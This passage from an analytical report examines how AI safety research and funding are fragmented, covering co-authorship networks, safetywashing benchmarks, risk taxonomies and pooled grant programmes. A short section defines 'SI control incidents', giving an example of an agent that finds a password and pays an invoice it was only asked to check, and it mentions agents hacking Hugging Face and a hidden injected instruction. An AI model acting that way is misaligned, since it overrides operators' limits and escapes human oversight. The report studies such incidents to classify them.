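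Homophily in the real network was 83.1%, much higher than chance would explain. Roytburg and Miller compared it with 1,000 versions of each of two kinds of random network, or *null models*. One kind kept all the links but shuffled the labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but changed who the links went to.

They also found that a few people hold the two groups together. When they traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, 88.1% of the chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their summary describes this as 5% of *papers* carrying more than 85% of the links between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors.)

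### How much of the split comes from the method?

The finding about the best-connected 5% of authors is hardly evidence about safety and ethics in particular. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, 86.4% of the chains still ran through those authors, less than two percentage points below the real figure. Most research fields have a few very prolific people who would connect almost any two groups of researchers.

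A subtler problem with the homophily figure is that the labels and links come from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, it links them and makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Suppose two authors have three papers each, including one they wrote together, and a coin toss decides each paper's label. If each author takes the label of most of their papers, the two will match 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they shared no paper. Shuffling labels among authors removes this effect from the random networks but leaves it in the real one. A fairer test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

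Mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, also complicate the 83.1% figure, although one stray keyword is enough to make someone mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, because someone with only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has only ethics papers. Every link between exclusive authors would therefore fall inside a group. The published percentages fit together exactly if the network has just two groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to one of them. If so, many members of each "camp" have worked on both subjects.

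The keywords may also create some of the divide. Two similar papers can get different labels because "explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword. The language model's instructions list a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms as an example of ethics research, so the Canadian pair's hiring audit would count as ethics almost by definition, even though it suited a CIFAR call for AI safety projects. The keywords could also hide some of the divide, since "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list and could make an ordinary paper on bias look mixed. The language model assigned its own category to each paper it kept, so comparing those categories with the keyword labels would be an easy way to check for these errors.

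Roytburg and Miller's other network is more convincing. It links papers that share an author, so a paper's label doesn't depend on its links. Homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 50% if links were random. Safety and ethics researchers seem to work mostly apart, but less so than the headline figure suggests. In this network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% in randomly labelled networks. The share was even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%.

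Specialisation alone would produce some of this separation, because people write papers with colleagues who share their methods and often their building. A similar study of heart surgeons and cancer surgeons would probably also find high homophily, even though they don't disagree about what "medicine" means. The null models rule out chance but not specialisation. Running the same analysis on two topics within safety, such as interpretability and robustness, would help. If those researchers are equally separate, the dispute over definitions probably isn't the cause.

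Separation would do harm if useful findings from one group of researchers did not reach the other, and there is some indirect evidence that this happens. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It put only five in a category for problems that robustness and ethics researchers have documented well over the years but safety testers tend to overlook, such as models that fail when conditions change and harms that fall mainly on vulnerable people. However, sorting the benchmarks required judgment, and the review put many existing tests for bias in other categories.

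### When money and attention move apart

Funding for an AI safety topic and research attention to it often change years apart, according to a dataset that appeared in 2026. The dataset lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, influential papers and the founding of organisations, and covers 129 actors and 18 research directions. Its compiler also counted preprints on each topic, which allows a rough check of whether funders' definitions largely determine what researchers study. If they did, papers on a topic should multiply after grants for it do.

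Interpretability is the most extreme case. Preprints on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but the dataset has only about $1 million of grants specifically for it. That is about 37 times the research expected from the average relationship between money and papers. In governance, money came first, with grants rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities had no itemised grants before 2024, then received about $97 million, nearly all of it in two years.

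These gaps don't show that funders chose badly, because AI companies pay for much interpretability research themselves, and people who work on governance often write reports for governments instead of preprints. The compiler also classed some large government programmes, including money for the British institute, as "field-building", although that institute does a lot of testing. Still, interpretability research grew almost tenfold with very little visible grant money, which is hard to explain if the scope of grants determines what people study.

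### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Many other critics made similar claims that year, after AI researchers and executives signed public statements about human extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke this argument into premises so that they could check each one. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

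- AI attracts more hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The argument then concludes that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found little support for most of the argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues accept there could be some trade-offs, for example over whether to spend effort on cleaning bias out of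 training data. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the examples.

The political examples are less convincing now, though. Swoboda and colleagues also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The following month, the British government told AISI not to work on bias but to continue its work on loss of control. This closely resembles what the critics predicted, but British ministers cited national security, and neither government argued that extinction mattered more than discrimination. Years of talk about catastrophe may have made AISI's narrower remit easier to defend, but this is hard to prove.

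The best test of the effect on the public is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The second included 1,500 Britons, and nearly all the other participants were American. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in content.

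Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, except in the first experiment, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. If the distraction claim were right, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

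The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. In all groups of that experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

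These results are fairly strong evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, but they don't show what years of such headlines would do. News coverage may also be less one-sided than those headlines. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news media in 27 countries, found that existential risk was a small part of the reporting on AI's harms, well behind social and legal problems.

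The experiments also don't settle the question of budgets, because a survey respondent can worry more about everything at once, while a foundation can spend each dollar only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Funders still pay for work on AI's present effects. Ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years for subjects including work, democracy and education, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported the first grants from the foundations' shared fund, with $8 million for named organisations and $10 million for an open call. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a twentieth of what the funders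 in Manifund's bulletin expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

That large difference doesn't show that one kind of work took money from the other, because that depends on what donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so without its AI safety programme the money might have gone to preventing malaria rather than auditing hiring software. Spending by a body that funds both kinds of work would be better evidence. The British technology ministry could publish what it spent on fairness research before and after AISI dropped bias, which would show whether other programmes made up the difference.

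### Capability work with a safety label

Safetywashing, or presenting general improvements as progress on safety, could also distort priorities, because funders who believe such claims may pay for improvements that companies would have made anyway.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capability score per model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models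 tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising powerful models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer, as a measure of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
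| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A developer could therefore improve its scores on the first four without doing any safety research. Some funders with narrow scopes exclude bias and welcome alignment, yet it is much harder to pass off capability gains as safety progress on Discrim-Eval, which resembles the hiring audit, than on the benchmarks for alignment and oversight. Bias tests can still have this problem. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting scores on BBQ's *unambiguous* questions as a safety measure, when those scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

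Ren and colleagues would define AI safety as research goals that measurements can distinguish from general capability. That seems too strict. If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about drug doses, patients are safer, and a safety engineer would count the improvement whatever caused it. But a high correlation between safety and capability scores is a good reason not to credit safety researchers with the improvement or pay them extra for it.

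Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined safety tests for AI agents using up to 22 newer models, and found that a test's correlation with capability can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of *safe* records they recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's official score has a worse flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

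The tests also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising safe records. Wang and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. A company that wanted to look safe could choose a test that favoured its model, even if none of the tests simply measured capability.

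Research sometimes changes purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, began as alignment research and is now a standard way to make chatbots useful. In the 2026 dataset, the number of preprints on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

### The case for several definitions

The evidence shows that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, and that developers can report general improvements as progress on safety. It doesn't establish that the dispute over definitions caused the separation, that important findings have been lost because of it, or that relabelled work has taken grants from better projects, though all three are plausible. It is also plausible that attention to extinction has reduced budgets for present harms, but the evidence on public opinion mostly points the other way.

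Using different definitions also has a benefit, because it makes funders less likely to all overlook the same problem. Suppose four funders each have a 30% chance of ignoring a problem that later turns out to be serious. If they all use one definition, there is a 30% chance that nobody funds work on it. If they decide independently, the chance is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. Real funders aren't independent, because they share donors, advisers and grantees, so the actual benefit is smaller.

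The field's history gives some support to this argument. As David Krueger remembers it, most AI researchers once thought alignment was an unreal or silly problem. If they had written the only definition of AI safety, early alignment work might have found no funding. Similarly, if AISI's current remit were the only definition, nobody would fund research on biased hiring as AI safety.

Expert opinion gives funders little reason to fund only one definition of AI safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave AI capabilities that could cause mass harm an average severity rating of 3.49 out of 5, and harm from people acting on false information 3.44. However, they thought the mass-harm capabilities were more likely to be catastrophic (21.5% against 12.8%), and an average can hide two groups that disagree completely.

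But having several definitions of AI safety helps only if they lead people to look for different problems, and so far this has happened less than one might hope. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known risks with questions or triggers chosen in advance, and only two test for unforeseen failures. Funders also need to publish what they exclude, because otherwise each may assume that someone else is funding it.

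## Shared taxonomies and research agendas

If funders all recorded their grants under the same codes, they could see what the others don't fund without agreeing on a definition of AI safety. Suppose one foundation spends $4 million on biased decisions and $1 million on weapons risks, another spends $6 million on misaligned models and $3 million on weapons risks, and a government institute spends $5 million on weapons risks. They may disagree about which of these grants count as "safety". But once they publish the amounts under common headings, anyone can see that all three fund work on weapons risks and that none funds work on, say, dangerous interactions between AI agents. They could then check their projects on weapons risks for duplication and decide whether the gap matters.

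British health funders have worked roughly this way since 2004. Carter, Sherbon and Viney (2016) write in *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data* that it requires a committed partnership between funders, a way to collect the same data every few years, and a common classification. AI safety has several candidates for the classification.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

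The most detailed candidate for a shared taxonomy is a database that merges existing lists of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains that these lists often use the same word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens.

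According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version of the repository contained about 770 risks from 43 documents. By March 2026, the repository had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents, nearly all of them published after 2020. The researchers searched databases of papers and preprints, followed references, and asked experts what they had missed. They left out documents that covered only one kind of risk or one industry.

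To sort the risks, they took an existing taxonomy, tried to code the entries with it, and revised it until it could hold the ones that didn't fit. They did this twice. Their *causal* taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. Their *domain* taxonomy records the kind of harm, using 24 subdomains in seven domains:

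- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Only the last of these seven domains has "safety" in its name, but the repository covers them all and does not specify which belong to AI safety. Funders who define AI safety differently could therefore use the same records, and each could add up only the subdomains it counts as safety.

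The 74 documents cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. More than three-quarters discuss the system safety domain, but only 7% discuss risks from interacting AI systems, and only two documents discuss AI welfare. A funder who used a typical document as a checklist would overlook most of the subdomains. However, funders do support some of the rarely discussed topics. Schmidt Sciences had a call devoted to interacting agents in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy has a fund for work on AI sentience.

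The domain taxonomy has some weaknesses as a way of coding grants. About 13% of the repository's entries didn't fit it, because they lacked detail or didn't describe a risk. Some subdomains also overlap. A chatbot that could help someone make a nerve agent might belong under weapon development or under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently, so two funders might publish different codes for identical grants.

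### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a much shorter list in the second International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence for policymakers. They cover only general-purpose AI and only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They divide eight risks into three categories:

- *Malicious use*: scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
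- *Malfunctions*: unreliable systems and loss of human control
- *Systemic risks*: effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices

The list has some political weight, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. But the writers can change the list between editions. The 2025 report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The writers dropped these because they thought rigorous analysis would help most where uncertainty is greatest, and because a United Nations scientific panel would consider broader effects.

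The Canadian pair's hiring audit therefore fit clearly into a category in the 2025 report but not in the 2026 one. The closest 2026 category is reliability, which mostly covers invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. A funder that sorted its grants by the reports' categories would seem to have stopped paying for research on bias even if its spending hadn't changed.

The categories can also differ from those in law. In this report, "systemic risks" come from the widespread use of AI across society, and include large-scale job losses. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A grant on biological weapons would therefore count as malicious use in the report but as systemic risk under the Act.

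### The Singapore Consensus

Another approach is to classify the research instead of the risks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, do this with four areas, which they divide into 13 numbered topics:

- *Risk assessment*, such as testing models and measuring their effects on people
- *Development*, which means specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does so
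- *Control*, which means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary
- *Societal resilience*, such as responding to incidents and tracing the actions of AI agents

The 2025 version had only three areas. The contributors added the last one because a growing number of incidents persuaded them that preventing harm wasn't enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on the MIT repository and on research agendas from AISI and AI companies, so these candidates aren't entirely independent.

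The Consensus lists contributors, not signatories. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the 2026 meeting, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes. The writers revised the text after several rounds of comments and tried to keep to points of broad agreement, but contributors and their employers don't necessarily endorse every priority.

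The Consensus is meant to inform research funding, and some of the people involved have ties to funders. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, is a contributor. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, sits on the steering committee. Their participation makes it more likely that funders know about the priorities, but it isn't evidence that the priorities changed any grants.

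The scope of the Consensus would also limit its use as a coding scheme. It excludes policy research, so much of Coefficient Giving's governance work would have no code. It also excludes specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which safety engineers study a great deal.

It handles disputed words sensibly, though. Its glossary defines "alignment" as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour, which is the shift David Krueger complained about. It also states that its definitions apply only within the document, so people with different views of alignment can use it without accepting its definition elsewhere.

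### Shared practice for testing

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of government institutes, has tried to agree on methods instead of categories. Its *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators who test language models automatically, often with another model as the grader. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI describes it as the network's first such guidance.

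Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. Under the guidance, they should define that ability precisely before choosing a test. They should then check that the questions measure it, that the test isn't so easy that the best models all get similarly high scores, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They should also compare the automatic grader's marks with human marks on a sample of answers.

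Evaluators comparing models should score every answer by the same criteria. But they may prompt each model differently if they want to find out the best it can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

The guidance doesn't cover tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or studies of how much a model helps people do something. These tests and studies cover much of what the British and American institutes most want to know. The network plans to give particular attention to agents next.

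Evaluators can also follow the guidance without agreeing on what to test for. In a hiring example, it advises them to consider whether the employer would rather avoid missing strong candidates or screen out weak ones. An evaluator could do that well without checking whether the model treats men and women equally.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members had agreed that tests should have clear objectives and account for different languages and cultures, which would help the researchers working on Nigerian Pidgin. But their discussions with industry left open whether an evaluator should start with a "risk model", a theory of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. An evaluator who did so would have to decide which harms matter, and the definitions of safety differ on this.

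### One narrow definition in use

In October 2026, three American agencies defined a single type of event precisely enough for people to use the definition without settling what "safety" means. The National Law Review explains that an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine an operator's rules, controls or security measures. These measures must be there to limit the agents' task or keep it under human oversight. ("SI" is super intelligence, the federal government's new term for ordinary AI.)

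A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. If a company asks an agent to check invoices but not pay them, and the agent finds a password and pays one without anyone telling it to, that is a control incident. If an attacker had hidden an instruction to pay in the invoice, the agencies would count the payment as instructed, so the attack would be the primary cause.

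The two categories can overlap. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it was probably a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering dividing its main incident guidance in a similar way, with one part on cybersecurity and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

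People could still disagree about which actions are "significant" and about controls the operator never wrote down, but it is fairly easy to see what falls outside the definition. For example, a model that ranks female applicants below male ones wouldn't normally cause a control incident, because the operator asked it to rank applicants.

### One grant under two schemes

Funders using different schemes could classify the hiring audit differently. In the MIT domain taxonomy, it belongs under unfair discrimination. A coder might also add "unequal performance across groups", since a risk can have more than one domain. In the causal taxonomy, the harm is probably unintentional and arises after the model's release. The cause is less clear. The model ranks the applicants but may have learned its biases from people, so a coder could reasonably choose "AI", "human" or "other".

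In the Singapore Consensus, the same audit belongs under system evaluations because the researchers test a model with applications they prepared. If they followed real applicants, the audit would fall under the topic covering effects on people. If the employer used a simple scoring program, the audit would not fit any category, since the Consensus is mainly about general-purpose AI.

Adding two other grants makes the difference clearer:

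| Grant | MIT domain taxonomy | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring audit | Unfair discrimination | System evaluations |
| Testing whether a chatbot can help make a nerve agent | Weapon development, or dangerous capabilities | System evaluations |
| Retraining a model to rank applicants fairly | Unfair discrimination | Design and implementation |

Each grant needs both an MIT code and a Singapore code. The MIT codes group the audit with the retraining project, so a funder using them alone couldn't tell whether the money for bias went to finding it or fixing it. The Singapore codes group the audit with the nerve agent test. A funder using only those might see generous support for evaluations and not notice that nearly all of it went to weapons tests.

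The Singapore Consensus partly combines them. In a note for policymakers, it matches its research topics to seven subjects, which include cyberattacks, child safety and loss of control but not bias.

### Who uses the codes

Most visible uses of the MIT taxonomy do not involve grants. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website where users can choose a subdomain and see the matching risks, real incidents and governance documents together. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers from MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, coded more than 1,000 governance documents under several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists collections of incidents, expert opinions and ways to reduce risks, but no collection of grants.

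Funders often publish their own categories instead, as Open Philanthropy, AISI and the OpenAI Foundation have done. Manifund's Trace database is probably closer to a shared record, but the funders don't assign its subject labels.

Coefficient Giving helped pay for the fellowship that produced the Navigator, a tool based on a shared taxonomy. Publishing its own grants under the same codes would be a modest further step and would cover more than half of Manifund's expected total for 2026.

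### What coding showed health funders

Britain's Health Research Classification System gives each grant two codes, one for the disease and one for the type of research, such as prevention or developing treatments. The 11 largest public and charitable funders contributed 9,901 grants to the first analysis, which covered 2004–05. Two people coded each grant independently, and the team then reviewed the results. By 2014 the analysis included 64 organisations and about 91% of public and charitable spending on British health research.

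The first analysis showed that 69% of the money went to basic biology and the causes of disease, and only 2.5% to prevention. In 2006, a government review led by Sir David Cooksey used these figures to recommend that future funding increases favour turning discoveries into treatments. *Largest study of UK health research funding released today*, from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, reports that the share for diagnosing disease and developing and testing treatments rose from 22% in 2004 to 35% in 2022. Prevention's share rose from 2.5% to 7.1%.

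It is hard to say how much of this was due to the codes. The Cooksey review was mainly about government money, but the three largest charities had the biggest proportional gains in diagnosis and treatment development. A joint funding programme for prevention started in October 2004, halfway through the year the first analysis covered, so the finished analysis can't have prompted it.

Carter and colleagues suggest that this programme accounts for about half the rise in prevention spending by 2014. But they compare the £34 million it committed over four rounds with a rise of £72 million in *yearly* spending. The programme's share of the rise was probably much smaller, so more of the increase remains unexplained.

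Cancer funders provide a less encouraging example. Members of the International Cancer Research Partnership code each project by type of cancer and type of research. They classify the research using the Common Scientific Outline, which has 34 codes in six groups. *Trends in International Cancer Research Investment 2006-2018* (Abudu, Bouche and colleagues, 2021) analysed projects from 120 organisations. It found that total funding rose from $5.6 billion to $8.5 billion a year, but prevention's share stayed between about 7% and 9%. The National Cancer Institute reports that prevention was still the smallest category in 2023, at 7% of the international cancer grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

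The codes made the low share of funding for prevention easy to see, but it stayed low. Over the same 12 years, pancreatic cancer's share of funding for specific cancers rose from 1.7% to 4.6%. Funders had the same kind of record for both subjects, so the record alone can't explain why only one share grew.

A dominant funder can also limit what shared codes achieve. The US National Institutes of Health provided $7.3 billion of the $8.5 billion in 2018, so the smaller funders couldn't have changed the overall balance much even if they had all acted on the data. AI safety has a similar problem, though Coefficient's share of the funding is smaller.

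### Coding rules worth copying

The cancer funders solved several problems that AI funders would face. When a project fits more than one code, they split its money among the codes by percentage, so that they count each dollar only once in the total. When they adopted a new version of their categories in 2014, they recoded all their older projects. Otherwise, a change in categories, like the one between the two International AI Safety Reports, would look like a change in spending.

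They also measured how consistently people applied the codes, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two people agree on 75% of grants but would agree on 50% by chance, they have achieved half of the possible improvement over chance, so kappa is 0.5. Kappa for the cancer coders was 0.85 for the six main groups and 0.69 for the finer codes. The MIT taxonomy has no comparable figure from outside coders.

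Finer codes give more detail but take longer to apply and are harder to apply consistently. The British system for classifying health research is deliberately coarse, so a study of Alzheimer's disease appears only as "neurological". According to the University of Cambridge, researchers who wanted to learn more about prevention had to design a new scheme and apply it to 1,156 grants from 49 funders. UKRI's *UK Primary Prevention Research* (2021) found that early detection was studied much less than prognosis, and that research on the wider influences on people's health needed more investment.

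### Which kinds of fragmentation could this reduce?

The table compares the schemes against the four signs of fragmentation. Most entries for the AI schemes describe what could happen if funders or evaluators used those schemes.

| Scheme | Gaps | Duplicated work | Records that can't be compared | Separate communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | Could show which harms get little money | Could show which grants to check | Could help, if coders agree | Lists bias and misalignment together |
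| International AI Safety Report | Would miss bias and privacy | Too broad to help much | Categories change between editions | Brings together experts from many countries |
| Singapore Consensus | Could show neglected technical research, but not policy | Points out research that rivals could share | Needs rules for coding grants | Brings together rival companies and countries |
| Network's testing practice | Little effect | Could let evaluators reuse each other's results | Helps with automated tests | Mainly connects government institutes |
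| "SI control incident" | Little effect | Little effect | Helps with one type of event | Little effect |
| Health research codes | Showed low spending on prevention | Let funders search for similar projects | Made many funders' grants comparable | Help researchers find collaborators |

Codes are least reliable for finding duplication. Two grants for testing AI models' weapons knowledge may fund work on different models or different questions, so someone still has to read the descriptions. The cancer partnership publishes project titles and abstracts but shows funding amounts only to members. AI funders with confidential grants could do the same, though they would also have to withhold some descriptions.

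A shared index might also help someone who studies biased hiring find an alignment researcher who has a useful test, but it can't make the two of them collaborate.

Three or four AI funders could try this cheaply by choosing 200 past grants and asking two people to code each one independently, by harm and by type of research. If the coders agreed much less often than the cancer coders did, the funders would need to rewrite the categories before using them to look for gaps.

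## Pooled funds and joint calls

Funders can coordinate research funding without a shared taxonomy. They can put their money into a pooled fund with one selection process, or issue a joint call and keep separate budgets.

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, is somewhere between a pooled fund and a joint call. It has awarded over £27 million to about 60 projects. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers, counting AISI itself. They include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), and philanthropies and investors such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Sympatico Ventures.

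Some of these backers define safety differently in their other programmes. CIFAR has paid for work on bias as AI safety research, while AISI leaves bias to others and Schmidt Sciences excludes most of it. They didn't have to settle this difference to fund the Alignment Project, because the research it funds must address one of two questions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists these as how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten our collective security, even if the systems try to, and how to design systems that don't try to take such actions. Researchers usually call the first problem control and the second alignment, and the Canadian pair's hiring audit addresses neither.

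### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers at any university, start-up or non-profit in the world could apply, as could independent teams. UK AISI's *How to apply* describes the same two stages as in AISI's Challenge Fund. AISI first assessed expressions of interest for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with their sponsor's help, and a panel that didn't include the sponsors judged the proposals.

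UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. One funded team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including "memory design". Developers can shape an AI system's behaviour by making it forget something, which employers can't do with people. Another team, at Stanford, is testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could better predict what kind of model they will get.

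Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees can also get credits for cloud computing and commercial models, which let university teams run experiments they couldn't normally afford. AISI's alignment researchers can advise them throughout the project, and private backers may invest in work that could become a business. AISI tailors the support to each team.

### What the contributors control

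The fund started with over £15 million, which wasn't enough to cover the good proposals. Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, wrote in November that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short. By February 2026, new backers had added £12 million, nearly half of it from OpenAI.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* promised that the money would not influence the selection process, only increase the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that could get grants. This promise is more believable because AISI had drawn up its shortlist before it announced OpenAI's contribution.

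OpenAI says it used less power than the Alignment Project's general rules give funders, so it treated the Project as a pooled fund. The rules let each funder score full applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to the grants it pays for. Another funder could therefore treat the Project as a joint call and choose applications that suit its own aims.

CIFAR's contribution looks more like a joint call. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects, all at Canadian universities, which CIFAR funds through its existing research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Each project gets $165,000 for one year and may be funded for a second. The first year totals $660,000 and two full years would total $1.32 million, so the $1 million in the headline is probably a rounded budget, not the sum of the awards.

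In one of the four, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. To show that it fails less than once in a million attempts, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure. Jiang plans to use statistical methods for rare events, which already exist in other fields but which few people use on language models.

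This arrangement lets a Canadian public programme support Canadian researchers while using British reviewers and advice. It also means that the same four grants can appear in both AISI's and CIFAR's announcements, so adding up the two programmes could count them twice.

### The second round

When Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), it said a second round would open that summer. By August, however, AISI said on its website that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The second round therefore seems never to have opened. AISI does expect to run other academic grant programmes.

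AISI gave no reason on the website, but a loss of staff may have contributed. Irving now leads Resolution, the new alignment organisation, which lists researchers from AISI's alignment team among its founders. That team had helped to review the 800 applications and was supposed to advise the winners. If this is the explanation, 16 backers were relying on a small group of experts in one government institute. A pooled fund can protect researchers if one donor leaves, but it makes them dependent on the organisation that runs it.

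### Other shared programmes

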